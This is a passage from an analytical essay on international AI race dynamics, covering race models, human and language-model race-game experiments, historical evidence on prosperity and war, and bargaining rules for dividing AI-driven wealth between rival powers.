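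Each side's belief that its own system is safer can make matters worse. Suppose A thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. A then believes that going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 to it, or ten times the cost of deploying. It would deploy even if the technology had no other value. The person in the Time essay who expects to sprint across the ice more carefully than Bob reasons the same way, and Bob may think that he would be the more careful one.

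Tan expects better monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time for safety work. But near the end, a laggard whose monitoring shows that the leader is about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system at once. A credible promise to share the prize would reduce that danger, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with such a promise.

### Races between people

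These models assume that the players calculate correctly, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played a race game. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed.

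Players also earned a small amount each round:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

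The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups. A 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, raised this to 64%. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble didn't predict how they played.

The payoffs make this persistence easy to understand. In a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, two players who always choose safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins and earns about 99 points on average, even with a maximum risk of 90%. With a prize of 1,000 instead of 100, the same choice would also raise the player's payoff, from 509 to about 909. But if the players split the original prize equally regardless of who was ahead, choosing unsafe once would lower the payoff from 59 to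 about 54. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize at 100 and didn't test equal sharing, so their experiment doesn't show how people would respond to either change. They cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risks when more of the prize went to the winner.

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The strongest pattern was imitation, with the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubling if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival's last move gives a player no reason to change their own. However, people also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

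The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The analysis also can't show that falling behind caused anyone to take risks.

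A more basic difference from the AI race is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner, so players could reduce their own danger by playing safe. In Tan's model, a cautious state still suffers from its rival's disaster, so real competitors might have less reason to be careful than these players had. The players also risked only £2, far less than real competitors would.

### The same race between language models

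*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the game and compared their first five rounds with the human players'.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Each model kept to a fairly narrow style of play, while people varied widely.

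Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models chose the unsafe option. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the researchers told it that it was running a risk-seeking company, the pattern reversed to 63% when leading and 50% when last. This may be because players that often choose the unsafe option tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time regardless of position. Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Moving from the most cautious description of the company to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

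Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. More capable models would probably do better, but the researchers didn't run this full test on them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how AI systems would advise a government in a real race, and a worse guide to how governments would behave.

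### Role-playing with richer choices

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which people acted as governments and AI companies and, unlike laboratory players, could negotiate, spy and go to war. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so the game seldom had a single winner. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying the technology. Players found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and often cheated on them.

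This evidence consists of what three facilitators remembered and judged important, and people may be quicker to start an imaginary war than a real one. But the facilitators had watched nearly 200 hours of play, and their view of what led to good endings bears directly on the loser's payoff. They came to think that rivals must agree to let both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement were in place. The agreement would assure governments of political independence, which a share of the wealth would not provide by itself.

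## Has prosperity reduced war?

History is a better guide than laboratory games to what governments do when lives and territory are at stake. Prosperity can mean that a state is rich, grows quickly, trades heavily with its rival, or owns something its rival would like to take. Historically, each of these has had its own relationship with war, and AI-driven abundance could change all of them at once.

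### Being rich and getting richer

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign policy aims explain why some pairs of countries avoid fighting. He tested this on yearly data about pairs of countries, mostly from the Cold War. A modern economy depends less on land than on skills and machinery, so a developed state has less to gain from taking its neighbour's territory, much as Angell had argued. But a rich state can also afford to send forces far away. Gartzke found that development made disputes less likely between neighbours and more likely between distant countries. This is reassuring for neighbours such as France and Germany, but not for the United States and China, which are separated by an ocean.

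Open markets also help by making threats of war costly. When a leader threatens war, investors pull out their money, which gives a rival more reason to believe the threat. This reduces the bluffing that Fearon identified as a cause of war. Great wealth in a closed economy would not have this effect.

Gartzke also claimed that economic conditions account for the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, replied that this result depended on leaving out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, adding controls for region, and treating time incorrectly. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tested whether economic factors were strong enough to explain the pattern and found that only financial openness was, and only in the 1980s under one set of definitions. This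 matters for Drexler's argument because AI could make China as rich as any democracy without making it democratic. Development and markets could still have their own effects on conflict even if they don't explain the democratic peace.

Countries may also become more prone to war as they escape poverty, then less prone as they grow rich. *Violent Adolescence* (Boehmer and Sobek, 2005) examined all states between 1870 and 1992 and found that those at a middle level of development were the most likely to start and join military conflicts. A likely reason is that very poor states lack the means to fight abroad and very rich ones have less to gain. A thousandfold rise in wealth would eventually carry every country past this middle level, but poor countries would have to pass through it first.

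Fast growth seems to make conflict more likely. *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Boehmer, 2010) found that economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict with other states in a worldwide sample from 1875 to 1999. Boehmer's explanation is that several good years make leaders more willing to answer a challenge and escalate. Growth in military spending didn't have the same effect, so the result isn't simply that growing states buy more weapons. Slowdowns didn't lead to conflict either, which counts against the popular idea that leaders start wars to distract people from hard times. *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War* (Boehmer and Sacko, 2023) also found that growth makes war more likely, and that trade and democracy restrain this effect. Boehmer and Sacko attribute the effect to the optimism that growth creates.

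China is an obvious exception. Its income per person has risen more than twentyfold since the late 1970s, and it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But if Boehmer is right on average, the risk of war is higher while countries are getting rich than once they are rich, and Drexler's argument has to hold during that riskier period.

Wars between great powers appear to follow economic upswings. *Data Analysis 3*, a chapter of Goldstein's 1988 book on long economic cycles, uses a list of 119 wars between 1495 and 1975, including 64 in which great powers fought each other. It compares battle deaths with "long waves", economic upswings and downswings that together last about fifty years. In nine successive waves up to 1918, the worst fighting came near the end of an upswing. The Second World War was an exception because it came near the beginning of one.

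Goldstein's pattern is much weaker evidence than Boehmer's that growth leads to war. Goldstein dated the waves largely from prices, and in a shorter account he writes that most of the evidence supports the idea that wars cause the waves in prices. Governments borrow and print money to fight, so prices tend to peak when the fighting does.

### Does trade prevent war?

Trade gives both sides something to lose from war, but its effect on conflict is hard to measure because war also destroys trade. Large neighbours also have more opportunities both to trade and to fight. France and Germany have traded a great deal and fought several wars, while Bolivia and Mongolia trade almost nothing and have never fought. A researcher who ignores size and distance could therefore miss a real benefit of trade.

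Two earlier studies had reported that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, found that one had left out the distance between countries when explaining disputes, and the other had not adequately allowed for countries' size. When they corrected both studies, trade again promoted peace. Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins (2010), in *Trade and Conflict*, also estimated both directions of influence together, but concluded that the peaceful effect of trade was not robust. They had examined size and distance too, along with how researchers treat missing trade records and define conflict.

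Newer studies look for changes in trade that politics didn't cause. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight between 1962 and 2014. Ships from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Cheaper flights therefore made a great difference to trade between those two countries, but little to trade between Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq became more peaceful as flying got cheaper, trade is a plausible reason.

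CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the researchers behind the study it describes, reports that doubling trade between two countries reduced their probability of military conflict by roughly 30% and made their governments less likely to see each other as threatening rivals. The Soviet Union opened its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, and a separate test based on this change gave the same result. This is the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict, but aircraft also carry students, tourists and diplomats, and their contacts could account for part of the effect.

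Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found a smaller benefit in data for 1976 to 2014. Between two democracies, a doubling of trade was associated with a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a dispute. That is about a tenth of the average across all his observations, which was 0.44%. The link was weaker when only one of the countries was a democracy, and he found none between two authoritarian states. He couldn't separate cause from effect as well as Feng and colleagues could, because he had to abandon his planned method and rely on trade from earlier years instead. But his result is a reason not to apply the 30% figure directly to the United States and China.

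Hostility between the United States and China is already reducing their trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) estimate in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* that worsening relations between countries over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide. Trade between the United States and China accounts for half of that amount.

The effect of abundance would depend on whether peace comes from the amount of trade or from how much each country depends on it. Suppose trade with China equals 2% of American output, and both economies and the trade between them grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. If each doubling of trade cut the risk of conflict by 30%, the total reduction would be 97%. But trade would still equal 2% of American output, so if peace comes from dependence, the risk might not change at all. Nobody has observed ten doublings of this kind,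 so the 97% only illustrates how different the two outcomes could be.

AI could make countries less dependent on each other. Making an advanced chip now requires machines, materials and expertise from several countries, and a war would cut off the supply. If automated factories could eventually make almost anything from local materials, each power could become far richer and need the other less. Existing trade may also reduce dependence on any one partner. A 2008 study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that countries that trade widely with the rest of the world have less to lose by fighting any one partner, and fight more. Ito reproduced that pattern with trade figures from the same year as the conflict data, but not with figures from four years earlier, which Martin and his coauthors had used.

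### Wealth within reach

Wealth can also give a neighbour a reason to attack. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) measured how far oil fields lay from the border or coast of neighbouring countries between 1946 and 2001. It counted a year as hostile if either country used force against the other, which includes attacks and blockades as well as wars. Its estimates hold the countries' other characteristics at their average values.

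| Oil in the two countries | Estimated chance of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither has oil | 3.1% |
| One has oil, at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other as far away as possible | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

When only one country had oil and it lay very far from the border, the risk of war was about the same as when neither country had oil. So the danger seems to come from wealth that an army could reach, and from one side having much more to gain than the other.

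Caselli and colleagues mostly compare one country's relations with several neighbours, asking, for example, whether it clashes more with the neighbour whose oil is near the border. Those two countries might also quarrel for unrelated reasons. Comparing the same two countries before and after an oil discovery would be more convincing, but there were too few discoveries, and most of the effects lose statistical significance in that test. The main results do hold for oil discovered after the border was set, so they don't simply reflect past winners drawing borders around the oil.

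Two neighbours whose oil lies equally far from their shared border face a similar risk of conflict to two with no oil. This gives some support to dividing the gains from AI evenly. It also counts against Wohlforth's fear that equality provokes contests over rank, though rank may matter less to ordinary neighbours than to great powers.

AI wealth is hard to place on this scale because an army can't march from China to a data centre in Virginia, but a spy can copy a valuable model from anywhere. Taiwan's chip factories are the closest counterpart to oil near a border, though an invader would find them harder to use than an oil well because they need foreign equipment and skilled engineers to keep running. Like many large oil producers, they have a powerful customer with an interest in defending them.

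Rivals have sometimes shared control of a valuable prize near a border. After the Second World War, France proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. Coal and steel were then essential for making weapons, so shared control would make it harder for either country to rearm in secret. War between them is now almost unthinkable. But Germany had just lost a war and was under occupation, and both countries depended on American protection, so neither was as free to refuse such an arrangement as China or the United States would be.

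### Coffee and oil

Research on civil wars shows why greater wealth can push people towards both peace and violence. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Since civil war can damage an economy, they used changes in rainfall to isolate growth that conflict hadn't affected. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half. They argue that this is because people with little to lose are easier to recruit. Antonio Ciccone later challenged the result. He argued that it came from unusually high rainfall two years before the conflict rather than from a recent drought, and that the link disappeared in newer data.

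Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found both effects when they compared Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. When coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, violence rose more in places that grew more coffee, because lower wages there made fighting more attractive relative to work. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in places that produced oil, where armed groups could seize or extort the extra revenue.

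Suppose a worker earns 1 unit a year but could instead join an armed group with a one in ten chance of seizing 5 units. Fighting is worth 0.5 units on average, so he keeps working. If wages and spoils both rise a thousandfold, his choice doesn't change. But if spoils rise a thousandfold and wages only a hundredfold, fighting is worth 500 units on average and work is worth 100. A risk-averse worker might still keep his job, but fighting has become more tempting even though his wages have risen.

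The two effects work in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in an average. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* found no significant average effect of oil wealth on the probability of conflict in a large panel of countries, then examined whether the effect depends on where the oil is.

AI wealth would be distributed more like oil wealth than coffee wealth. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a high coffee price raises wages. AI services would do the work themselves, so most of the income would go to whoever owned the computing power. A government could pay everyone a share, but the payments would discourage fighting only if people expected to lose them by joining a rebellion.

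Governments that go to war risk losing output rather than wages. If a war would halt the supply of chips and shut down the AI economy, AI wealth would discourage fighting, as income from coffee does, because abundance would depend on cooperation. Replacing soldiers with machines could weaken this restraint, since a government would no longer have to persuade well-off citizens to risk their lives.

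The source of a state's income may also affect what it wants. Jonathan Markowitz and his colleagues argue that governments that get their income from land and natural resource rents have a stronger interest in controlling territory than those that get it from producing goods and services. The Arctic fits this argument well. As melting ice made the region's resources easier to reach, Russia, which depends heavily on oil and gas, built up its forces there much more than the United States or Canada did. But Russia also has the longest Arctic coastline and bases important nuclear forces there, so its reliance on oil and gas can't fully explain the buildup.

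This is less encouraging for an economy built on AI than it first appears, even though such an economy would be very different from one based on farming and mining. If AI made labour and expertise nearly free, the remaining limits on production would be energy, minerals and places to put machines. Owners of those things would then receive more of the income, and governments might again care more about territory. Solar power and recycling would ease these limits, though they need land and materials too. A much larger economy might also draw on orbits and asteroids, which countries have not yet divided among themselves.

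### The hard case of 1914

The First World War is the usual counterexample to claims that prosperity brings peace, because it followed decades of growth and Britain and Germany were major trading partners. In 2012 Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied that the war began where economic ties were weaker. Britain, France and Germany had settled several earlier crises without fighting. The war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, then spread to Russia and, through alliances, to the powers that traded most with each other.

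This defence of trade is reasonable but limited. If strong ties couldn't keep Britain and Germany out of a war that began elsewhere, the United States and China could also be drawn into a conflict over Taiwan or the Philippines that neither had planned.

Russia's growth made war more likely, because some German leaders saw its economy and railways expanding and preferred to fight before it became too strong. Copeland emphasises this fear of decline, and adds in *Economic Interdependence and War* that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If they think a rival will cut them off, their dependence on trade gives them a reason to seize what they need. By this reasoning, China's need for foreign chips discourages war as long as it expects to keep buying them, and American export controls could weaken that restraint.

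### Has war declined at all?

No great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War, and the world has become much richer in that time. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence had declined over the centuries, partly because commerce makes other people more valuable alive than dead. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in response to Pinker and other optimists, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Braumoeller measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so. He found a drop after the Cold War but no steady decline over the past two centuries.

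Simple counts don't show a decline either. Ito notes that military disputes between states did not become less frequent after 1945, and may have become more frequent in the 1990s, even as trade grew. But the number of countries also rose greatly, so there were more pairs that could have disputes.

Very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them proves little. If wars on the scale of the world wars started at random, on average once a century, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be e^(−0.81), or 44%. Even if they came every fifty years on average, the chance would be 20%. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) did a much more careful calculation with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He concluded that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from chance.

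A real decline in the risk of war would take a long time to detect, so Clauset's result doesn't show that the risk is unchanged. Goldstein suggested in 1988 that great-power wars might have become rarer since 1945 but would be shorter and even deadlier when they occurred. Battle deaths per year had already risen from about 156,000 at the peak of the Napoleonic Wars to over two million in the Second World War. If war has declined, wealth is only one possible cause, because nuclear weapons and American military dominance arrived at the same time as the postwar boom.

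### Expecting a windfall

Average income per person has risen roughly fifteenfold worldwide in the past two centuries, but no society has expected its resources to grow a thousandfold within the period its leaders plan for. Researchers can therefore use the historical record to test whether trade discourages war or nearby oil encourages it, but not how leaders would behave if they believed Drexler's forecast.

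A giant oil discovery is perhaps the closest precedent, since people know about the wealth before most of it arrives. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels (2014) found that such discoveries since 1946 raised the chance of armed conflict within the country by 5 to 8 percentage points. The effect was larger in countries that had recently had armed conflicts or coups. The windfalls were tiny by Drexler's standards, raising oil production per person by up to 50%, and some of the fighting came after production began. The fighters were also competing for control of one country's government, whereas the United States and China would each have a large AI industry of its own.

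States have also fought over wealth that didn't exist. By some accounts, hopes of finding oil contributed to the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, in which tens of thousands of Bolivians and Paraguayans died over a region where neither side had found oil.

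## How should the gains be divided, and measured against what?

Rivals who would rather share a windfall than fight over it still have to agree on shares, and knowing that both can gain doesn't tell them which shares to choose. Suppose A, the leader, holds 0.9 units today and B, the laggard, holds 0.1. If the total grows to 1.5 units, a third of possible splits leave both better off. If it grows to 1,000, 99.9% do. Each side would still prefer the split that leaves the other with only what it holds today, which is 0.1 for B and 0.9 for A.

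### A split measured from today

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one split. It starts from a baseline, the outcome each party expects without an agreement, and chooses the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in value over that baseline. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that only this rule meets four conditions:

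- No other split would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The scale on which a party measures its value makes no difference.
- If the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same.

With today's holdings as the baseline and logarithmic utility, A gains ln(*x* / 0.9) if it gets *x* of the 1,000 units, and B gains ln((1,000 − *x*) / 0.1).

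| A's units | B's units | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 6.32 | 8.52 | 53.8 |
| 565 | 435 | 6.44 | 8.38 | 54.0 |
| 700 | 300 | 6.66 | 8.01 | 53.3 |
| 900 | 100 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 47.7 |

The product is largest when A gets about 565 units and B gets about 435. A now has nine times as much as B, but would end up with only 1.3 times as much, because 0.9 and 0.1 are both tiny next to 1,000. With only 1.5 units to share, the same rule would give A 80%. A could fairly object that it is losing its lead, and propose that both sides grow by the same factor. That would keep today's proportions and give A 900 units and B 100.

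### When the alternative is a race

A might also say that today's holdings are the wrong baseline, because without a deal the two would race. Suppose the race costs nothing, and A has an 80% chance of winning 900 units and otherwise gets 100. The value of the race to A is

0.8 × ln(900) + 0.2 × ln(100) = 6.36,

which is also the value of a guaranteed 580 units. For B the odds are reversed:

0.2 × ln(900) + 0.8 × ln(100) = 5.04,

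or a guaranteed 155 units. With 580 and 155 as the baseline, Nash's rule gives A about 724 units and B about 276, or 72 to 28. A would reject the earlier offer of 565, since it values the race more highly.

If the race were dangerous, with a 10% chance of returning both sides to today's holdings, A's sure equivalent would fall to about 304 and B's to about 74, and the split would become 66 to 34.

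Tomasik expects a similar division in any compromise between rivals. He argues that shares will roughly follow each side's chance of winning, even though this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. But tying shares to those chances rewards racing during the talks. If A raised its chance of winning from 80% to 90% before signing, its share would rise from 724 units to about 805.

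Negotiators could prevent this by choosing a baseline date in the past. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change measured most countries' emissions against 1990 levels, seven years before they adopted it, so no country could improve its position by polluting more during the talks. But the date also gave Russia a large unearned allowance, because its industry had collapsed after 1990.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for signing early. In its example, the winner of a race between the United States and China controls 10,000 units and the loser falls to 1. At even odds, each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, so every split from 1% to 99% beats racing. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would demand at least 91%. Both would accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and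 92%.

The same calculation shows that the combined benefit of a deal shrinks, on average, as the odds become clearer. The leader has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the laggard can offer it a larger share to sign now. This assumes that both sides agree on the odds, and rival governments probably won't.

### How much the formula matters

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected that under Nash's rule a party can lose when its opportunities improve. They instead proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is what it would gain if the other side got nothing beyond its baseline. A third, egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain in value.

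| Rule | Split measured from today | Split measured from the costless race |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 565 / 435 | 724 / 276 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 547 / 453 | 722 / 278 |
| Egalitarian | 900 / 100 | 789 / 211 |

The baseline matters much more than the choice between the first two rules. Switching between those rules moves fewer than 20 units, while changing the baseline under either rule moves about 160 or more.

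The egalitarian rule is an exception. Under logarithmic utility, equal gains in value mean that both sides grow by the same factor, so when measured from today, the rule gives the same division as A's proposal to keep present proportions. Unlike the other two rules, it also requires comparing how much value A and B each get from their units.

How much a party wants additional units can matter as much as its baseline. Kıbrıs describes a general result that, under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. Suppose A and B each start with half a unit, A values every unit equally, and B has logarithmic utility. Nash's rule gives A about 851 of the 1,000 units, because B values each additional unit less as its share grows.

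This is awkward for Drexler, because a government that accepted his argument and said so would weaken its own bargaining position. Each side does better under Nash's rule by pretending to want every last unit. If both pretend and start from equal positions, they get equal shares anyway.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but rivals in AI can do so, for example by sabotaging data centres or cutting off chip supplies. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses bargaining methods in which each side tries to maximise its own value minus its opponent's. Under such methods, a side can benefit from threatening an action that would hurt both sides if it would hurt the opponent more.

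A threat can also raise a state's share under Nash's rule. Suppose B could carry out sabotage that would cut A's sure equivalent from 580 to 200 and B's from 155 to 100. If A believes the threat, B's share rises from 276 units to about 423 without B having to act. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance, but it would also strengthen the lagging state in negotiations, so states would have a reason to develop the ability to sabotage even if they never planned to use it.

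Rawls denied that a division based on the power to threaten could be just. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* responds by treating baselines as rights, chosen so that the parties have equal bargaining power. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), wanted to exclude from the baseline anything a party had gained by making others worse off. By that test, the baseline would exclude B's ability to wreck A's data centres and any advantage A had gained by blocking B's chip supply.

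Such limits are attractive, but a state that gains from threats has no obvious reason to accept them. An agreement to rule out threats is most likely early on, before either rival knows who will be able to make the more frightening ones.

### Who has a seat at the table?

Nash's rule divides the gains only among the parties whose agreement the deal requires. In a deal between the United States and China, the rule would give nothing to the nearly four-fifths of humanity who live elsewhere. It also wouldn't require either government to share anything with its own citizens.

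Adding parties to the talks can change how the gains are divided. If A and B have equal baselines, each gets 500 units. If A's leading AI company joins as a third party with the same baseline, each of the three gets a third, so A and its company together get 667. B would then want a seat for one of its own companies.

People not yet born cannot consent to an agreement or make threats over its terms. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years and leave the rest for later talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly allowed for a review after 30 years. Delaying part of the division would give later generations some influence, but whichever power was stronger by then would get better terms.

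Dividing the gains equally among people would avoid some of these problems. Bostrom and colleagues put world output in 2017 at about $11,000 per person, so after a thousandfold rise an equal share would be $11 million a year. Even under this rule, which is very unfavourable to rich countries, the United States would become more than 150 times as rich. But it has about 4% of the world's people and produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its share of the world economy would fall by more than four-fifths. A government that cares about relative power would probably reject this rule.

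Equal shares may not stay equal. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. According to Forethought, most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Limiting how much of a future share anyone could sell would reduce this danger.

Equal shares would also become hard to define if digital minds counted as people, because their owners could copy them to claim more. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who creates a copy should have to split their vote with it, and the same rule could apply to income.

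### A guaranteed minimum

A more modest approach is to guarantee everyone a minimum and let people and states compete for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues call a small but guaranteed amount of generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. One way to secure it is to spread influence among many actors with different values, and another is to make sure any dominant actor is at least slightly generous.

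They also argue that everyone should benefit from AI because everyone is exposed to its risks. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the gains if it goes well. Nobody could compensate her afterwards if an AI disaster killed her.

Under logarithmic utility, people who would survive a disaster need surprisingly little compensation for the risk of one. Suppose AI gives someone a 10% chance of losing 99% of their wealth. A gain of about 67% in the other 90% of cases would make up for that risk, and an AI-driven boom could easily provide it.

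A low minimum would do much less to calm rivals. Suppose A and B are each guaranteed 1 unit of the 1,000 and the winner takes the rest. The winner gets 999 times as much as the loser, a difference in value of 6.9. Guaranteeing each 100 units reduces the difference to 2.2, and 300 units reduces it to 0.85. A minimum that would end poverty could therefore still leave two great powers with strong reasons to race.

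### Losses that money may not repair

Drexler's Paretotopian outcomes require that people be better off than they are now, and a higher income doesn't guarantee that. Suppose AI makes a respected surgeon a hundred times richer but leaves nobody needing her skills. If she values income and professional standing equally, both on a logarithmic scale, the money compensates her for losing 90% of her standing but not for losing all of it. It also doesn't compensate her if she considers her work irreplaceable.

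Whether the surgeon gains also depends on the baseline. She may be worse off than she is today, but she would lose her standing even if AI arrived without any agreement, so compared with that future the deal brings her only gains. Drexler measures gains from the present but leaves out the disruption he expects in any case. That may be a reasonable way to choose between policies, but it doesn't justify telling the surgeon she will be better off than she is now.

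Bostrom and colleagues therefore want a fair degree of continuity. They worry that wealth and power will become more concentrated, and that people's future positions will bear little relation to their present ones. Continuity would protect people like the surgeon, but it would also favour those who are already rich and powerful.

### Are disputes over fairness worth having?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that a larger range of mutually beneficial outcomes reduces concern over competing ideas of fairness. The numbers support this if failed talks would leave both sides where they are today. In that case, B should accept no more than about a 5% chance that the talks collapse to get 435 units instead of 276, and A should accept no more than about 4% to get 724 instead of 565.

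People seem to insist less on fairness as the stakes rise. In an experiment in north-east India, which the economist Steffen Andersen and his colleagues published in 2011, one player proposed how to split a sum of money and another could accept the split or leave both with nothing. When the researchers raised the sum a thousandfold, refusals almost disappeared. But those players had no alternative to the offer, whereas A and B could race. If failed talks led to the costless race, B could reasonably accept up to a 44% risk of the talks collapsing in order to get 435 units instead of 276.

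Both sides may also hold out, each expecting the other to give in because it has so much to lose. An equal split might help them avoid this because it is the most obvious compromise. Measured from today's holdings, its product of gains is 53.8, close to the maximum of 54.0. A would turn down 500 units if it could race safely and the race was worth as much to it as a guaranteed 580. But if A thought the race had even a 2.3% chance of returning both sides to today's holdings, it would do better to accept the equal split.

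## Can a party that falls behind be guaranteed its share?

Even a division that both sides consider fair does B little good if A can cancel it later. Suppose they agree that A will get 900 of the 1,000 units and B 100. If A then gains a decisive strategic advantage, it can break the agreement and keep all 1,000.

People who design ways to share the gains from AI hope that the leading party, A, would hardly miss what it gave to B, the party that fell behind. Under logarithmic utility, giving B a fixed 10 units lowers A's utility by 0.105 if the total is 100, but by only 0.010 if the total is 1,000. Giving B a tenth of the total, however, lowers A's utility by 0.105 whatever the total is. Abundance therefore makes it easier for A to keep a promise of a fixed amount, but not a promise of a percentage.

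Something must hold A to its promise, even if the promise is easy to keep. Some proposals rely on goodwill or the courts, while others rely on A continuing to need something that B or a third country can withhold.

### Pledges and contracts

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. The donation rate depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

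| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or nearly 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equalled half of world output would owe about 44% of that profit.

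Companies might agree to this because they would sign before knowing whether they would ever earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost to a company with a 1% chance of such profits at about $650 million in 2019, which was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid paying through clever accounting, and admit that the clause alone probably couldn't stop a company that simply refused to pay. The contract depends on courts to enforce it. A government that took over the company could cancel the contract, and a company powerful enough to defy its government could ignore it. The donations would also go to humanity in general, so a rival state would have no claim to a particular share.

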